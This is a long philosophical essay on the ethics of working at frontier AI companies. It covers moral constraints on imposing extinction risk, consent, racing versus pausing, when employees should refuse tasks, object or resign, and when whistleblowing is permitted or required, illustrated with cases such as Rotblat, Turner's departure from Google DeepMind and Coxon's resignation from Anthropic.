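Pace and Nanda both assumed that some constraints exist. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander asks where constraints come from, hoping to learn whether supporting an AI company breaks one.

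He begins with the familiar idea that people should act as if everyone were going to follow their example. This explains why nobody should assassinate an elected leader, since a country where everyone shot the leaders they disliked would fall apart. But it also seems to imply that Ukraine should abolish its army, because there would be no more wars if every country did so. Ukraine would face disaster if it did this alone.

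So Alexander tries a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because other countries have armies, but it would be wrong to raise the first army in a disarmed world. One difficulty is knowing when a norm has stopped working. Several people have tried to assassinate Donald Trump. Alexander doesn't think even a successful attempt would entitle Republicans to retaliate, but someone eager to retaliate might disagree.

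The rule also permits things that seem wrong. Alexander could exaggerate the merits of an effective charity on his blog so that his readers would give it more money. There is clearly no working norm against mild misinformation online, yet he thinks he shouldn't exaggerate.

The best rule Alexander can find forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that your enemy would take advantage of your cooperation. Ukraine may keep its army because its enemies would exploit the lack of one. The blogger has to stay honest because other people's exaggerations aren't directed at him and don't doom him to failure. Alexander isn't entirely satisfied with this rule either. He would still think he had to be honest if he lost 10% of his subscribers by it, but he doesn't know how large a loss would change that, or whether any loss would.

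He concludes that neither side in the dispute about AI is breaking a constraint. AI companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, so if there was ever a norm against supporting them, it has broken down. He also finds no group that is holding back from supporting the most reckless companies and would be betrayed if others supported the most careful ones. Campaigners for a pause may have to chant slogans and ally with people they dislike, but so does everyone else in politics. He has some doubts about this reasoning, because a movement could be as bad as the worst existing one without breaking any working norm. He suggests that perhaps a movement should be no worse than average, or no worse than its opponents.

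Alexander notices that this reasoning seems to allow even serving as a concentration camp guard. Someone had asked in a Twitter poll whether people would take that job if they expected to get away with being only 90% as brutal as their average colleague. If the camps have no trouble finding guards, the norm against serving in them has broken down, and the prisoners would be slightly better off with the less brutal guard. Alexander thinks that a person can refuse the job only by acting as if everyone would follow his rule, while knowing that they won't. But the same reasoning implied that Ukraine should abolish its army.

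He seems to have gone back to his earlier rule here. His final rule lets you break a norm only if others already break it and keeping to it would let an enemy take advantage of you. A man who turns down the guard's job loses nothing to the other guards, just as the honest blogger doesn't lose everything to dishonest ones. Read strictly, the final rule therefore forbids the job. It might also forbid some AI jobs, because a company that stays out of the race could lose to a more reckless company, but an engineer who stays out doesn't let anyone take advantage of her. If she counts as losing because the future she hopes for becomes less likely, then the gentler guard also loses by refusing, since he hopes that the prisoners will suffer less.

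A broken norm is an odd explanation of why it is wrong to be a guard. Suppose the average guard beats ten prisoners a week and the gentler one beats nine. The gentler guard still beats nine innocent people himself, which is wrong whatever the other guards do. An AI engineer doesn't harm any particular person in this way. At worst, she makes a disaster more likely, so a constraint that applies to her has to be a constraint on imposing risks.

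### Small risks and large numbers of workers

Deontologists have had trouble with risk. Seth Lazar complains in *Duty And Doubt* that they have offered no systematic account of how to decide under doubt. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers what a constraint that holds regardless of the consequences could require when someone isn't sure whether an act would break it. He finds a serious problem with each possible answer.

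The constraint might forbid any act that has any chance of breaking it. Huemer points out that almost every act has some chance of doing that. If the rule against breaking promises worked this way, you could never do anything, because you might have promised not to do it and then forgotten. A ban on adding anything to the risk of extinction would cover AI engineers, but also the people who make their chips and perhaps the people who taught them mathematics. Nanda thought it might even cover Pace, because LessWrong has drawn attention to powerful AI and so may have hastened it.

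Alternatively, the constraint might forbid only acts that are certain to break it. It would then almost never apply, and it would not cover any AI engineer, because none is certain that her work will kill everyone.

The obvious compromise is a cut-off: the constraint against killing the innocent applies only when the probability that the victim is innocent is high enough. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this idea on a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, but nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, he isn't innocent and the constraint doesn't protect him. A cut-off might allow someone to shoot if there were less than a 5% chance that he was innocent. With several skiers, it could allow each shot but forbid firing them all, just as a limit on risk could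 permit each of two acts but not both.

Huemer sees the same problem in the criminal courts. Suppose judges convict only when they are 99% sure of guilt. Each conviction may be permissible, but in 10,000 convictions they should expect to punish about 100 innocent people. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, it is hard to explain why criminal courts are permissible.

Now suppose that 20,000 engineers work on advanced AI, that each adds 5 in a million to the chance of extinction, and that these risks add up. Suppose also that the cut-off is 1 in 1,000. All these figures are invented.

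| Who | Added chance of extinction | Compared with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 0.0005% | 200 times lower |
| A team of 100 | 0.05% | Half |
| A company with 4,000 engineers | 2% | 20 times higher |
| All 20,000 engineers | 10% | 100 times higher |

No engineer breaks the constraint, yet together they create a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. A lower cut-off would apply to each engineer, but also to many other people. At American accident rates, someone who drives about 400 miles also has a roughly 5 in a million chance of being in a fatal crash. The engineer's risk is far worse because it threatens 8 billion people, so a sensible limit would have to depend on the number of deaths as well as the probability. But once the limit depends on expected deaths, Nanda can ask why it shouldn't also depend on how many deaths the engineer expects to prevent.

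The table suggests that the company would break a constraint with a cut-off. Its engineers act separately, but the company hires and directs them all and decides whether to release what they have built. It imposes the whole 2%, and its executives can't claim to control only a tiny part of that. An ordinary engineer's responsibility would then be for complicity in what the company does.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend cut-offs against Jackson and Smith. They argue that constraints protect people one at a time, so one shouldn't add up risks to different people. If there is a 4% chance that one skier is innocent and a 4% chance that another is, neither has a complaint about the total. This argument may work for skiers, but it doesn't help AI companies, because their engineers all endanger the same people. The company in the table exposes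 every person on Earth to the whole 2% risk, so each person can complain without adding in anyone else's risk.

A deontologist could avoid these difficulties by forbidding only intentional harm. People usually know what they intend, even when they can't predict the results, though Jackson and Smith doubt that anyone can be completely sure. A constraint against intending to kill everyone would be easy to follow, but it would permit all the work that Pace wants to forbid.

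The size of the risk can't be all that matters, either. Suppose a man has 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. For fun, he picks one at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger. The stranger's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, which may be lower than his chance of dying in a fire caused by his neighbour's cooking. But only the man with the revolvers wrongs him, because he endangers him for no good reason, whereas everyone benefits from living in a society where people may cook. So an engineer who adds a tiny risk of extinction because the work is interesting can't defend herself just by saying the risk is tiny. She would have a better defence if the people she endangers also benefited from her work, and better still if they had agreed to it.

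### What consent would change

Mountaineers take risks with their own lives that it would be wrong to impose on a stranger. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, criticises utilitarians for making no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a serious danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it. If everyone on Earth freely agreed to the risks of AI development, one of the main objections to developing it would disappear. But young children can't consent to them, and if unanimity were required, a single objector could stop the work.

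Governments often accept risks on behalf of their citizens. Nanda gave the example of COVID-19 vaccination, when some countries delayed second doses so that more people could have a first. He thought this was clearly worthwhile, even though it might have helped resistant strains to spread. He expected the objection that governments are elected and Anthropic isn't, and answered that private vaccine manufacturers took part as well. But elected governments decided how far apart the doses should be, and could change that policy. The manufacturers were carrying it out.

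Carlsmith thinks private companies shouldn't have the power to impose this risk. He thinks that ideally no single government or international project would have that power either, though he is less sure that this is achievable. His view implies that a national licence would be better than nothing but couldn't provide consent from the rest of the world.

A reader of the exchange between Pace and Nanda suggested that Pace's first exception works somewhat like consent, because a company that openly asks society to shut it down has at least given people the chance to refuse. Nanda found this reasonable and was happy to hold Anthropic to such a standard, but he cautioned that governments often don't do what people would want if they were well informed.

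His reservation seems right. Suppose a factory owner warns a town that his plant might explode and begs the council to close it, but the council does nothing. The townspeople haven't agreed to live with the danger, but he has still treated them much better than an owner who tells them the plant is safe. Another participant thought that Nanda had again missed the point, which was that people shouldn't trust their own calculations when these favour crossing a moral line. A public warning would help a little here too, since it would encourage outsiders to check the company's calculations.

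A commenter on Samin's page guessed, without citing a survey, that there would be riots around the world if people learned that companies were creating minds with a double-digit chance of killing them all. When someone asked whether he would also have predicted riots against the creators of nuclear weapons, he replied that most people think it is simply not okay to risk extinction, and wouldn't care that one company's share of the risk was small.

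People might also answer differently about the industry than about a single company. In the earlier example, the risk was 30% without Anthropic and 27% with it. Someone could refuse to accept any of this risk and want the whole industry closed, but still prefer 27% to 30% if it stays open. A careful company might therefore be able to claim that people would want it to take part. To make this claim honestly, it would also have to tell them that, by its own figures, they would be safer if nobody took part.

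### Acting as one wants every company to act

If every company would prefer a world where nobody races to build superintelligence, perhaps each should stop, because that is what it wants all of them to do. Carlsmith again answers that some companies already in the race, and some that might join it, will continue whatever Anthropic does, so Anthropic can't make them stop by stopping its own work.

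Suppose one company is careful and another is careless. If both stop, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If only the careless company races, it is 30%, and if both race, it is 25%, because the careful company's safety research lowers the risk. The careful company should stop if the careless one will always copy it, since the risk then falls from 25% to 2%. But if the careless company will race regardless, stopping raises the risk from 25% to 30%.

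Carlsmith admits that some theories of rational choice might imply that Anthropic should follow the policy its reckless competitors would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds this less natural. It would be a strange way to deal with the careless company in the example, because that company isn't wiser and will race anyway.

However, his reply depends on how sure Anthropic can be that the others won't stop. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the careless company would stop if the careful one did. The risk after stopping is then 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30%, or 24.4%. That is slightly lower than the 25% from racing, so stopping would be safer even though the careless company probably wouldn't follow. If the chance is only one in ten, the risk is 27.2%, and the careful company should keep going.

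A company can also influence others who don't reason as it does. Pace thought that if Anthropic closed a business worth billions because it feared causing extinction, many people would become frightened, including employees of other companies and their friends. Another commenter on Samin's page guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the world would gain 5 to 10 years. He thought other developers mostly followed these three. For example, many people had been experimenting with training models to reason step by step, but they put vast resources into it only after OpenAI released o1, which did this well. However, a machine-learning expert who had given up capabilities work about ten years earlier found it very hard to estimate what difference this had made. These are all guesses about the number that matters most in the example.

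Stopping alone may not be the best policy for a company to want everyone to follow. A reader of *What Deontological Bars?* suggested that countries should disarm when others will too, and should avoid escalating first. Under this policy, Ukraine could keep its army, and nobody would have to wish that other countries would ignore the policy. The equivalent for an AI company would be to stop when enough of its competitors will, campaign for an agreement that makes them stop, and avoid speeding up the race in the meantime.

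Someone in the original exchange described a company that could race in roughly this way without breaking a constraint. It would release models no better than its top competitor's, immediately after the competitor did, and sell them for slightly less. It would also lobby for regulation and have governance strong enough to hold it to all this. He didn't think any existing company met this description. Carlsmith asks for less. He wants Anthropic to be ready to support efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely, and to watch closely how much risk its own work adds.

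An employee can check some of this by comparing her company's release dates and models with its competitors' and finding out what its lobbyists have asked legislators for. If her company keeps releasing the most capable models and opposes rules that would slow everyone down, she can't defend her work with Carlsmith's reply alone, because reckless competitors are at most a reason to keep up with them. She would also need to argue that getting ahead of them makes everyone safer.

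## When to change course: refusing work, objecting and resigning

When an AI company breaks its word, some of its employees owe something, and what they owe depends on the part they played. This can seem unfair, because most employees have no say in what the company promises.

### Five people at a company that broke its word

Suppose a company promised to stop training its models if they became too dangerous to handle. Three years later it drops the promise because its rivals never made one, much as Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, but nobody has released the company from its promise.

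The chief executive made the decision, so she is mainly responsible for the broken promise. She owes the public an honest account, in which she calls it a broken promise and not an update, and she owes an apology to the people who relied on it. If some of them joined the company because of the promise, she could let them leave early with the shares they would have earned by staying. She owes this even if the stakes justified her decision, just as Ruth would still owe her neighbour an explanation after pulling a man from a burning car.

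A researcher told his friends for years that the company would never break the promise. If he believed this, he didn't lie, but his friends were relying on his word as well as the company's. He owes them a correction, and he should tell them himself instead of waiting for them to read about it. If he sounded more certain than he had reason to be, he owes them an apology too. He should also tell the executives what he said on their behalf, because they may not know how many people heard it. He doesn't have to resign unless he also said he would leave if the company broke its word, because then he made a promise of his own.

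A company that breaks a promise wrongs an engineer who turned down another job because of it. That doesn't oblige her to leave, but her reason for taking the job has gone, so she should decide again, as if the company were offering her the job today on its present terms.

An accountant who never thought about the promise has nothing to apologise for. He could still become involved later. If his manager asks him to help hide what the company spent on safety, for instance, he should refuse.

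Someone who joins a month after the company drops the promise can't owe anyone an apology for dropping it. But she has less excuse than her colleagues for believing the company's next promise, and she shouldn't repeat it to outsiders as though it were reliable.

### Is the job a minor violation even for a sceptic?

Drake Thomas thinks that working in most roles at OpenAI or Meta AI is a mild violation of a moral rule, even for someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction. If he is referring to the companies' conduct, the five people suggest his claim is too broad.

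A sceptic about extinction risk who joined OpenAI in 2025 to make its computer chips run more efficiently had nothing to do with the computing power the company pledged to its Superalignment team, or with the secret agreements it gave departing staff. As a newcomer, her main duty is to be careful about what she repeats. But a manager who knew about the pledge and took the team's share of the chips for his own project helped to break a commitment, whatever he thinks about extinction.

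A better argument for Thomas's claim is that the sceptic, by joining the company anyway, weakens the penalty for breaking promises. A company that breaks its word may pay no fine, so the main penalty is that good people stop wanting to work there. That is a real reason to look elsewhere, but like a reason to join a boycott, it gets weaker if nobody else stays away. A much better job could also outweigh it, whereas a constraint is supposed to hold against gains of that size. The argument also applies to any company that has dropped an important commitment. Thomas appears to have written his comment before Anthropic withdrew the pause, so anyone who uses the argument now has to ask whether it covers Anthropic as well.

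### Leaving, complaining and refusing

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what people do when an organisation gets worse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished exit (leaving) from voice (staying and trying to change things). He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest.

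The same thing can happen when worried staff leave an AI company. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, describes a discussion there while the company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models. The first draft didn't say whether OpenAI would release a model that it had rated "Critical", the highest level of risk. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release models at the two highest levels unless it could first reduce the risk. But many, and perhaps all, of those who objected have since left, so they can't object from inside the company if somebody proposes to weaken the commitment.

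Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that makes people try voice before exit. Loyalty helps only if they might eventually leave, because managers can safely ignore a critic who never will. The threat of leaving seems to matter at AI companies. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff objections have achieved a lot for little effort, partly because many people there want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing talent if employees decide they are working for the bad guys.

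An employee can also stay and refuse a task. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that a group of engineers at Google had declined to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and that Google postponed it. Refusal suits someone who objects to one project but not to the whole company. The case for it also depends less on predicting the result than the case for the other options does, because the engineer avoids building the feature herself even if her protest fails and a colleague builds it.

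An employee who objects to a task has to refuse it openly, because if she accepts it and quietly does it badly, nobody learns that she objected. Refusing particular tasks is of little use to someone who objects to her whole job, such as a pretraining researcher who thinks nobody should be training larger models.

### Why the case for staying is hard to trust

People who stay at a company they have doubts about usually say that they have influence there, that they learn things outsiders can't, and that a worse person would replace them. Each claim can be true. If an alignment researcher leaves, her replacement in release meetings may well ask fewer questions.

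Hirschman saw a danger in this reasoning when he considered the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. The worse the policy became, the more important it seemed to stay and prevent something worse. If a company's decline always strengthens the case for staying, no decline can ever justify leaving. He also noticed that a government can tame its dissenters by making one of them the official doubter, because everyone then knows in advance what he will say and discounts it.

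Self-interest also encourages people to stay. Someone who has worked at a company for five years doesn't want to think they were wasted, although staying won't bring those years back. Her unvested shares give her a reason to put off the decision until next spring, but by then she will have been granted more and will have the same reason to wait.

A safety researcher may also keep postponing the test of her influence. Suppose she thinks her chance of winning any particular argument about a release is equally likely to be 30% or 10%, and she then loses five arguments in a row. That would happen about 17% of the time if the higher figure were right and 59% of the time if the lower one were, so she should now put only about 22% on the higher figure. She can avoid this conclusion by deciding that those arguments didn't count because she was saving her influence for the decision that matters. But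 if she discounts every defeat this way, she has no evidence that she has any influence.

### Conditions for leaving, written in advance

Saunders wrote his principles because he didn't trust himself to judge well from the inside, where he might be biased, misinformed or manipulated. He wanted rules that would limit the damage if he was wrong. Here AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a person can. In short, he asks people building it to:

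1. seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for risky decisions;
2. impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence of net benefit;
3. have an exit strategy when racing;
4. keep accurate information about how close the race is;
5. weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win against the risks of racing;
6. seriously try the alternatives, such as negotiation;
7. avoid giving power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account;
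8. notice when they can no longer uphold their own principles.

Saunders first suggested that benefits of perhaps ten times the costs could satisfy the second principle. A commenter asked him to imagine an American project with an 8% chance of losing control of its AI and a Chinese one with a 50% chance. Requiring a tenfold margin would stop the American project and leave the more dangerous Chinese one to continue without it. Saunders then dropped the ratio for extinction risk and said he would prefer something like 95% confidence that an action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias.

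The third and eighth principles are the most useful to an individual. Under the third, Saunders tells companies to write down the conditions under which they would stop racing, and an employee can do the same for her job. Once she has written in January that she will resign if the company releases a model before finishing its own safety tests, she will find it harder to decide in June that unfinished tests are normal. His warning signs for the eighth include having information withheld from you and seeing bad decisions that nobody corrects. He thinks leaving is the safest default in that situation. He later added that he wouldn't fault someone who thought it through and found no better alternative, though he would partly blame someone who never thought about it.

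It helps to give the list of conditions for leaving to a friend outside the company, who can hold the employee to it. When Alex Turner joined Google DeepMind as a researcher, an acquaintance offered to commit in advance to thinking he was "a massive jerk" if his Google shares ever led him to act selfishly.

Written conditions fail when the person who wrote them can't tell whether they have been met. Suppose an engineer resolves to leave if the military uses her company's model to choose targets. If the model runs on classified computers that her company can't inspect, she will never find out. She would do better to tie her condition to the company's contract with the military, which she may be able to read about. Conditions also fail when a company changes in small steps, none of them bad enough to trigger a condition, or when the danger is one she didn't foresee. She may then revise the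 list, but she should tell her friend why before the old condition is met.

### Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He hated the idea of the weapon, but he feared that Hitler would build one and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter him from using it. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their attempt. He asked to leave and was gone by the end of December.

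In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalled that security officers had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, and told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. His departure therefore persuaded no one else, and the project continued without him. At the time, all he achieved by leaving was to stop contributing to a weapon he could no longer justify. His public campaign against nuclear weapons came later.

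He also tried to explain why other scientists stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the time to argue about its use would come after the test. Others put the matter off until the war with Japan was over, and others feared for their careers.

Rotblat's decision was unusually clear because his reason for joining could expire. He joined in case Germany got the bomb, and he could find out that it wouldn't. An AI engineer who says he must beat less careful rivals has a reason that may never expire, since there will nearly always be a rival somewhere. To make his reason more like Rotblat's, he would have to say which rival he means, how far ahead his company must be before it can slow down, and how he would know when it was that far ahead.

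### Google's ban on weapons

Turner left Google DeepMind after months of trying to persuade the company to change. His account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), is detailed but one-sided. He says little about private conversations and admits that readers can't check what he does say.

Two commitments from 2018 were at stake. One was a public pledge not to take part in or support building, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. DeepMind signed it as an organisation, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean signed as individuals. The other was Google's AI principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons made mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

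In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Google could revise its own policy, but it could not release anyone from the pledge, because the signatories had made that promise themselves.

Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the department they worked for. He soon became more worried about the Pentagon, which wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models and was threatening Anthropic for keeping limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

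He thought Google wouldn't care if a hundred research engineers quit, but would care a great deal if Dean did. So he organised a petition, signed by about 250 colleagues, asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal without such limits. He also helped persuade Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The best evidence that the campaign had any effect is a New York Times report that the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google.

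In his own time, Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms that Google could offer instead. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred using AI to pick individuals out of bulk data. A board of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts, and a yearly report to employees would have listed any cases where management overruled it. Dean didn't take up the idea of leading the board. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal, but Turner never heard what they thought of it. Managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign.

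In late April, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Within days, news came out that Google had signed the deal. According to press reports, the contract says that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner found he could no longer work there and left without another job.

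In its defence, Google says that the world has become more dangerous and that companies should help democratic governments. Hassabis told an interviewer that the company's principles had not changed, because the basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In February, after an internal ethics review, it also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms, though it officially blamed a lack of resources. So people inside Google can sometimes stop a project, which is some evidence in favour of staying.

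Turner is right about the principles, however. Google replaced a list of things it would not do with a policy of weighing each case. Hassabis could argue that this was wise. He has said elsewhere that drawing bright lines years in advance isn't realistic, because they will probably be in the wrong places. But then he should defend the change instead of denying that there was one.

It is harder to say whether the signatories broke their pledge by staying, because selling a general-purpose model to an army isn't obviously the same as supporting autonomous weapons. Turner replies that Google agreed not to control how the Pentagon uses the model, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". This is fair, since the doctor who didn't turn the page couldn't use his ignorance of what was on it as an excuse. Turner thinks a signatory has three honest options: explain publicly how staying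 fits the pledge, say plainly that he no longer holds it, or quit. The first two take little effort, so it is hard to excuse a signatory who does none of the three.

Dean left Google in August 2026 to launch a company with colleagues. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge, but notes that nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon deal. That credit seems generous. If Ruth helps her neighbour only because her other plans fell through, she has kept her promise but hasn't shown that she took it seriously. And if staying did violate the pledge, Dean had been violating it for three months by the time he left.

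Turner probably owed no more than an objection, since he doesn't describe making any promise about weapons to outsiders, and he did far more than object. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. With more than 600 signatures on the last letter and two known resignations, Google's managers could reasonably have guessed that most of the signatories would stay whatever the company decided.

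### A letter that nobody had to resign over

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that progress. The statement eventually had more than 1,200 signatories.

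The signatories objected without resigning, and their objection was mild. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes with approval that they asked for preparations and didn't call for a slowdown now. They also didn't specify how bad the dangers might be, which let people with very different fears sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking.

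The signatories also included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An engineer takes little risk by signing a letter her chief executive has also signed, and she isn't objecting to anything he has done. The signatories addressed their demand to the government. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, said he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, but he said this only in a personal comment.

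Still, a worried employee may think that she is the only one, or that her bosses would laugh at her, and an open letter with a thousand names can prove her wrong in a way that private complaints can't. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. An employee who signed can now ask her own company what it is doing to make pacing possible, and her signature commits her to very little if she doesn't.

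### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts quoted in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight.

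The Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives more specific reasons. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really grasped the danger. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company, one that would need extraordinary confidence that no better course was available. He was hopeful about an agreement among American companies but less hopeful about avoiding a global race. He thought avoiding one might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

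He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise. He told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Mills's headline calls him a whistleblower, although he mainly offered a judgement about the race, not evidence of hidden misconduct.

Coxon had moved from OpenAI that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he arrived after it had withdrawn the pause commitment in February. That makes him closer to the newcomer, who could have read the current policy before accepting the job, than to the engineer who joined because of a promise. He may well have read it and still hoped for something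 better than he found.

He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. This makes his warning more credible, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Those shares could give him a motive to attack Anthropic, but he attacked OpenAI as well, and the slowdown he wants would probably cost both companies money.

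Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day but stayed at the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc thinks the two men reached opposite conclusions about the same argument, that a company which stops just gives the lead to someone less worried.

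Coxon and Hubinger may not disagree that much, because they had different jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable. If he thought the race was a reckless gamble, he was helping to raise the stakes every day, and he could hardly refuse the harmful part and keep the rest. Hubinger works on the problem that both men fear nobody will solve in time. His reply also shows that exit and voice can help each other. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) distinguishes this resignation from earlier ones by the agreement of people still at Anthropic. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because a senior colleague confirmed it, and far fewer people would have noticed Hubinger's opinion if Coxon hadn't resigned.

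Other researchers have left with warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, saying that the world was in peril. In an interview reported by NDTV in the autumn, Turner said that OpenAI and Anthropic should each slow down without waiting for an agreement.

Hubinger's candour is a good reason to believe that he isn't staying because he has deceived himself, but it also raises the question of how long his reasons for staying will hold. A company that has no plan today might have one next year, but someone who stays to help write it can always say it needs a little longer. He could guard against this by setting a date by which he expects a credible plan and saying what he will do if there isn't one.

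## When whistleblowing is permitted and when it is required

A whistleblower is an insider who discloses serious wrongdoing or danger, without the organisation's permission, to someone who can act on it. This differs from refusing a task, complaining to managers or resigning, which an employee can do without revealing anything her company wants to keep secret.

Suppose Maya tests models at an AI company whose published safety policy requires 50 tests for dangerous abilities before each release. The company runs 30, releases the model and announces that it has completed its tests. If Maya asks her manager about the missing 20, she is making an internal complaint, though some laws protect this as whistleblowing too. If she writes online that 50 tests were never enough, she is dissenting in public, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, and sharing her opinion but no secrets. If she sends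 a reporter the plans for the company's next product, she is leaking, because the plans are secret but don't show any wrongdoing. She blows the whistle if she takes proof of the missing tests to a regulator or a newspaper.

### Breaking one promise to expose another

Maya signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined her company. If she condemns the company for breaking its promises, she has to explain why she may break that agreement.

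Maya could answer that the stakes are high enough, but Anthropic gave much the same reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause. If high stakes alone are enough to justify her choice, she can only object that the executives have misjudged the stakes.

A better answer is that she never promised to help hide wrongdoing. A company can fairly expect its staff to protect its research and its customers' data, but not to help it deceive the public. If Ruth promises to keep her neighbour's secrets and then learns that he is stealing from the old woman downstairs, few people would think her promise covers the thefts. The pause commitment is different, because competition was one of the pressures it was supposed to withstand.

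This answer also limits what Maya may disclose. She may reveal the test records, but not the design of the model or her colleagues' salaries. If a project is lawful and the company hasn't lied to anyone about it, she can't use this answer to justify disclosure and has to appeal to the stakes instead.

80,000 Hours mentions a more awkward case in which someone takes a job at a laboratory developing dangerous biotechnology so that she can blow the whistle if she sees something particularly dangerous. If she intends to report only serious wrongdoing, she can sign the confidentiality agreement as honestly as Maya did. But if she intends from the start to pass on whatever she thinks the public should know, she is making a promise she doesn't mean to keep. The laboratory could fairly object, even if her disclosures proved valuable.

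### De George's five conditions

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test in the early 1980s. He was interested in whether Ford's engineers should have gone public about the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. His conditions are roughly these:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to its employees or the public.
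2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. If her superior did nothing effective, she has exhausted the company's internal procedures, going as far as the board if necessary.
4. She has, or can get, documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger.
5. She has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

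If the first three hold, De George thinks she may blow the whistle. If all five hold, she must.

The second and third conditions give the company a chance to put things right, which is often the quickest remedy. If Maya's manager runs the missing tests the next morning, she doesn't need to go public. But managers can use official channels to bury a complaint. Saunders recalls that Leo Szilárd and other scientists on the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman through the chain of command, and the general in charge responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. So these conditions should have an exception when the danger is urgent, or when the people who would receive the complaint are the ones responsible.

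Oddly, De George requires good evidence only for the duty to blow the whistle, not for permission to do so. Taken literally, his first three conditions would let Maya publicly accuse her company on a hunch, provided the danger was real and she had complained internally first. Since a false accusation can ruin innocent colleagues, she should need reasonable evidence before she is permitted to go public.

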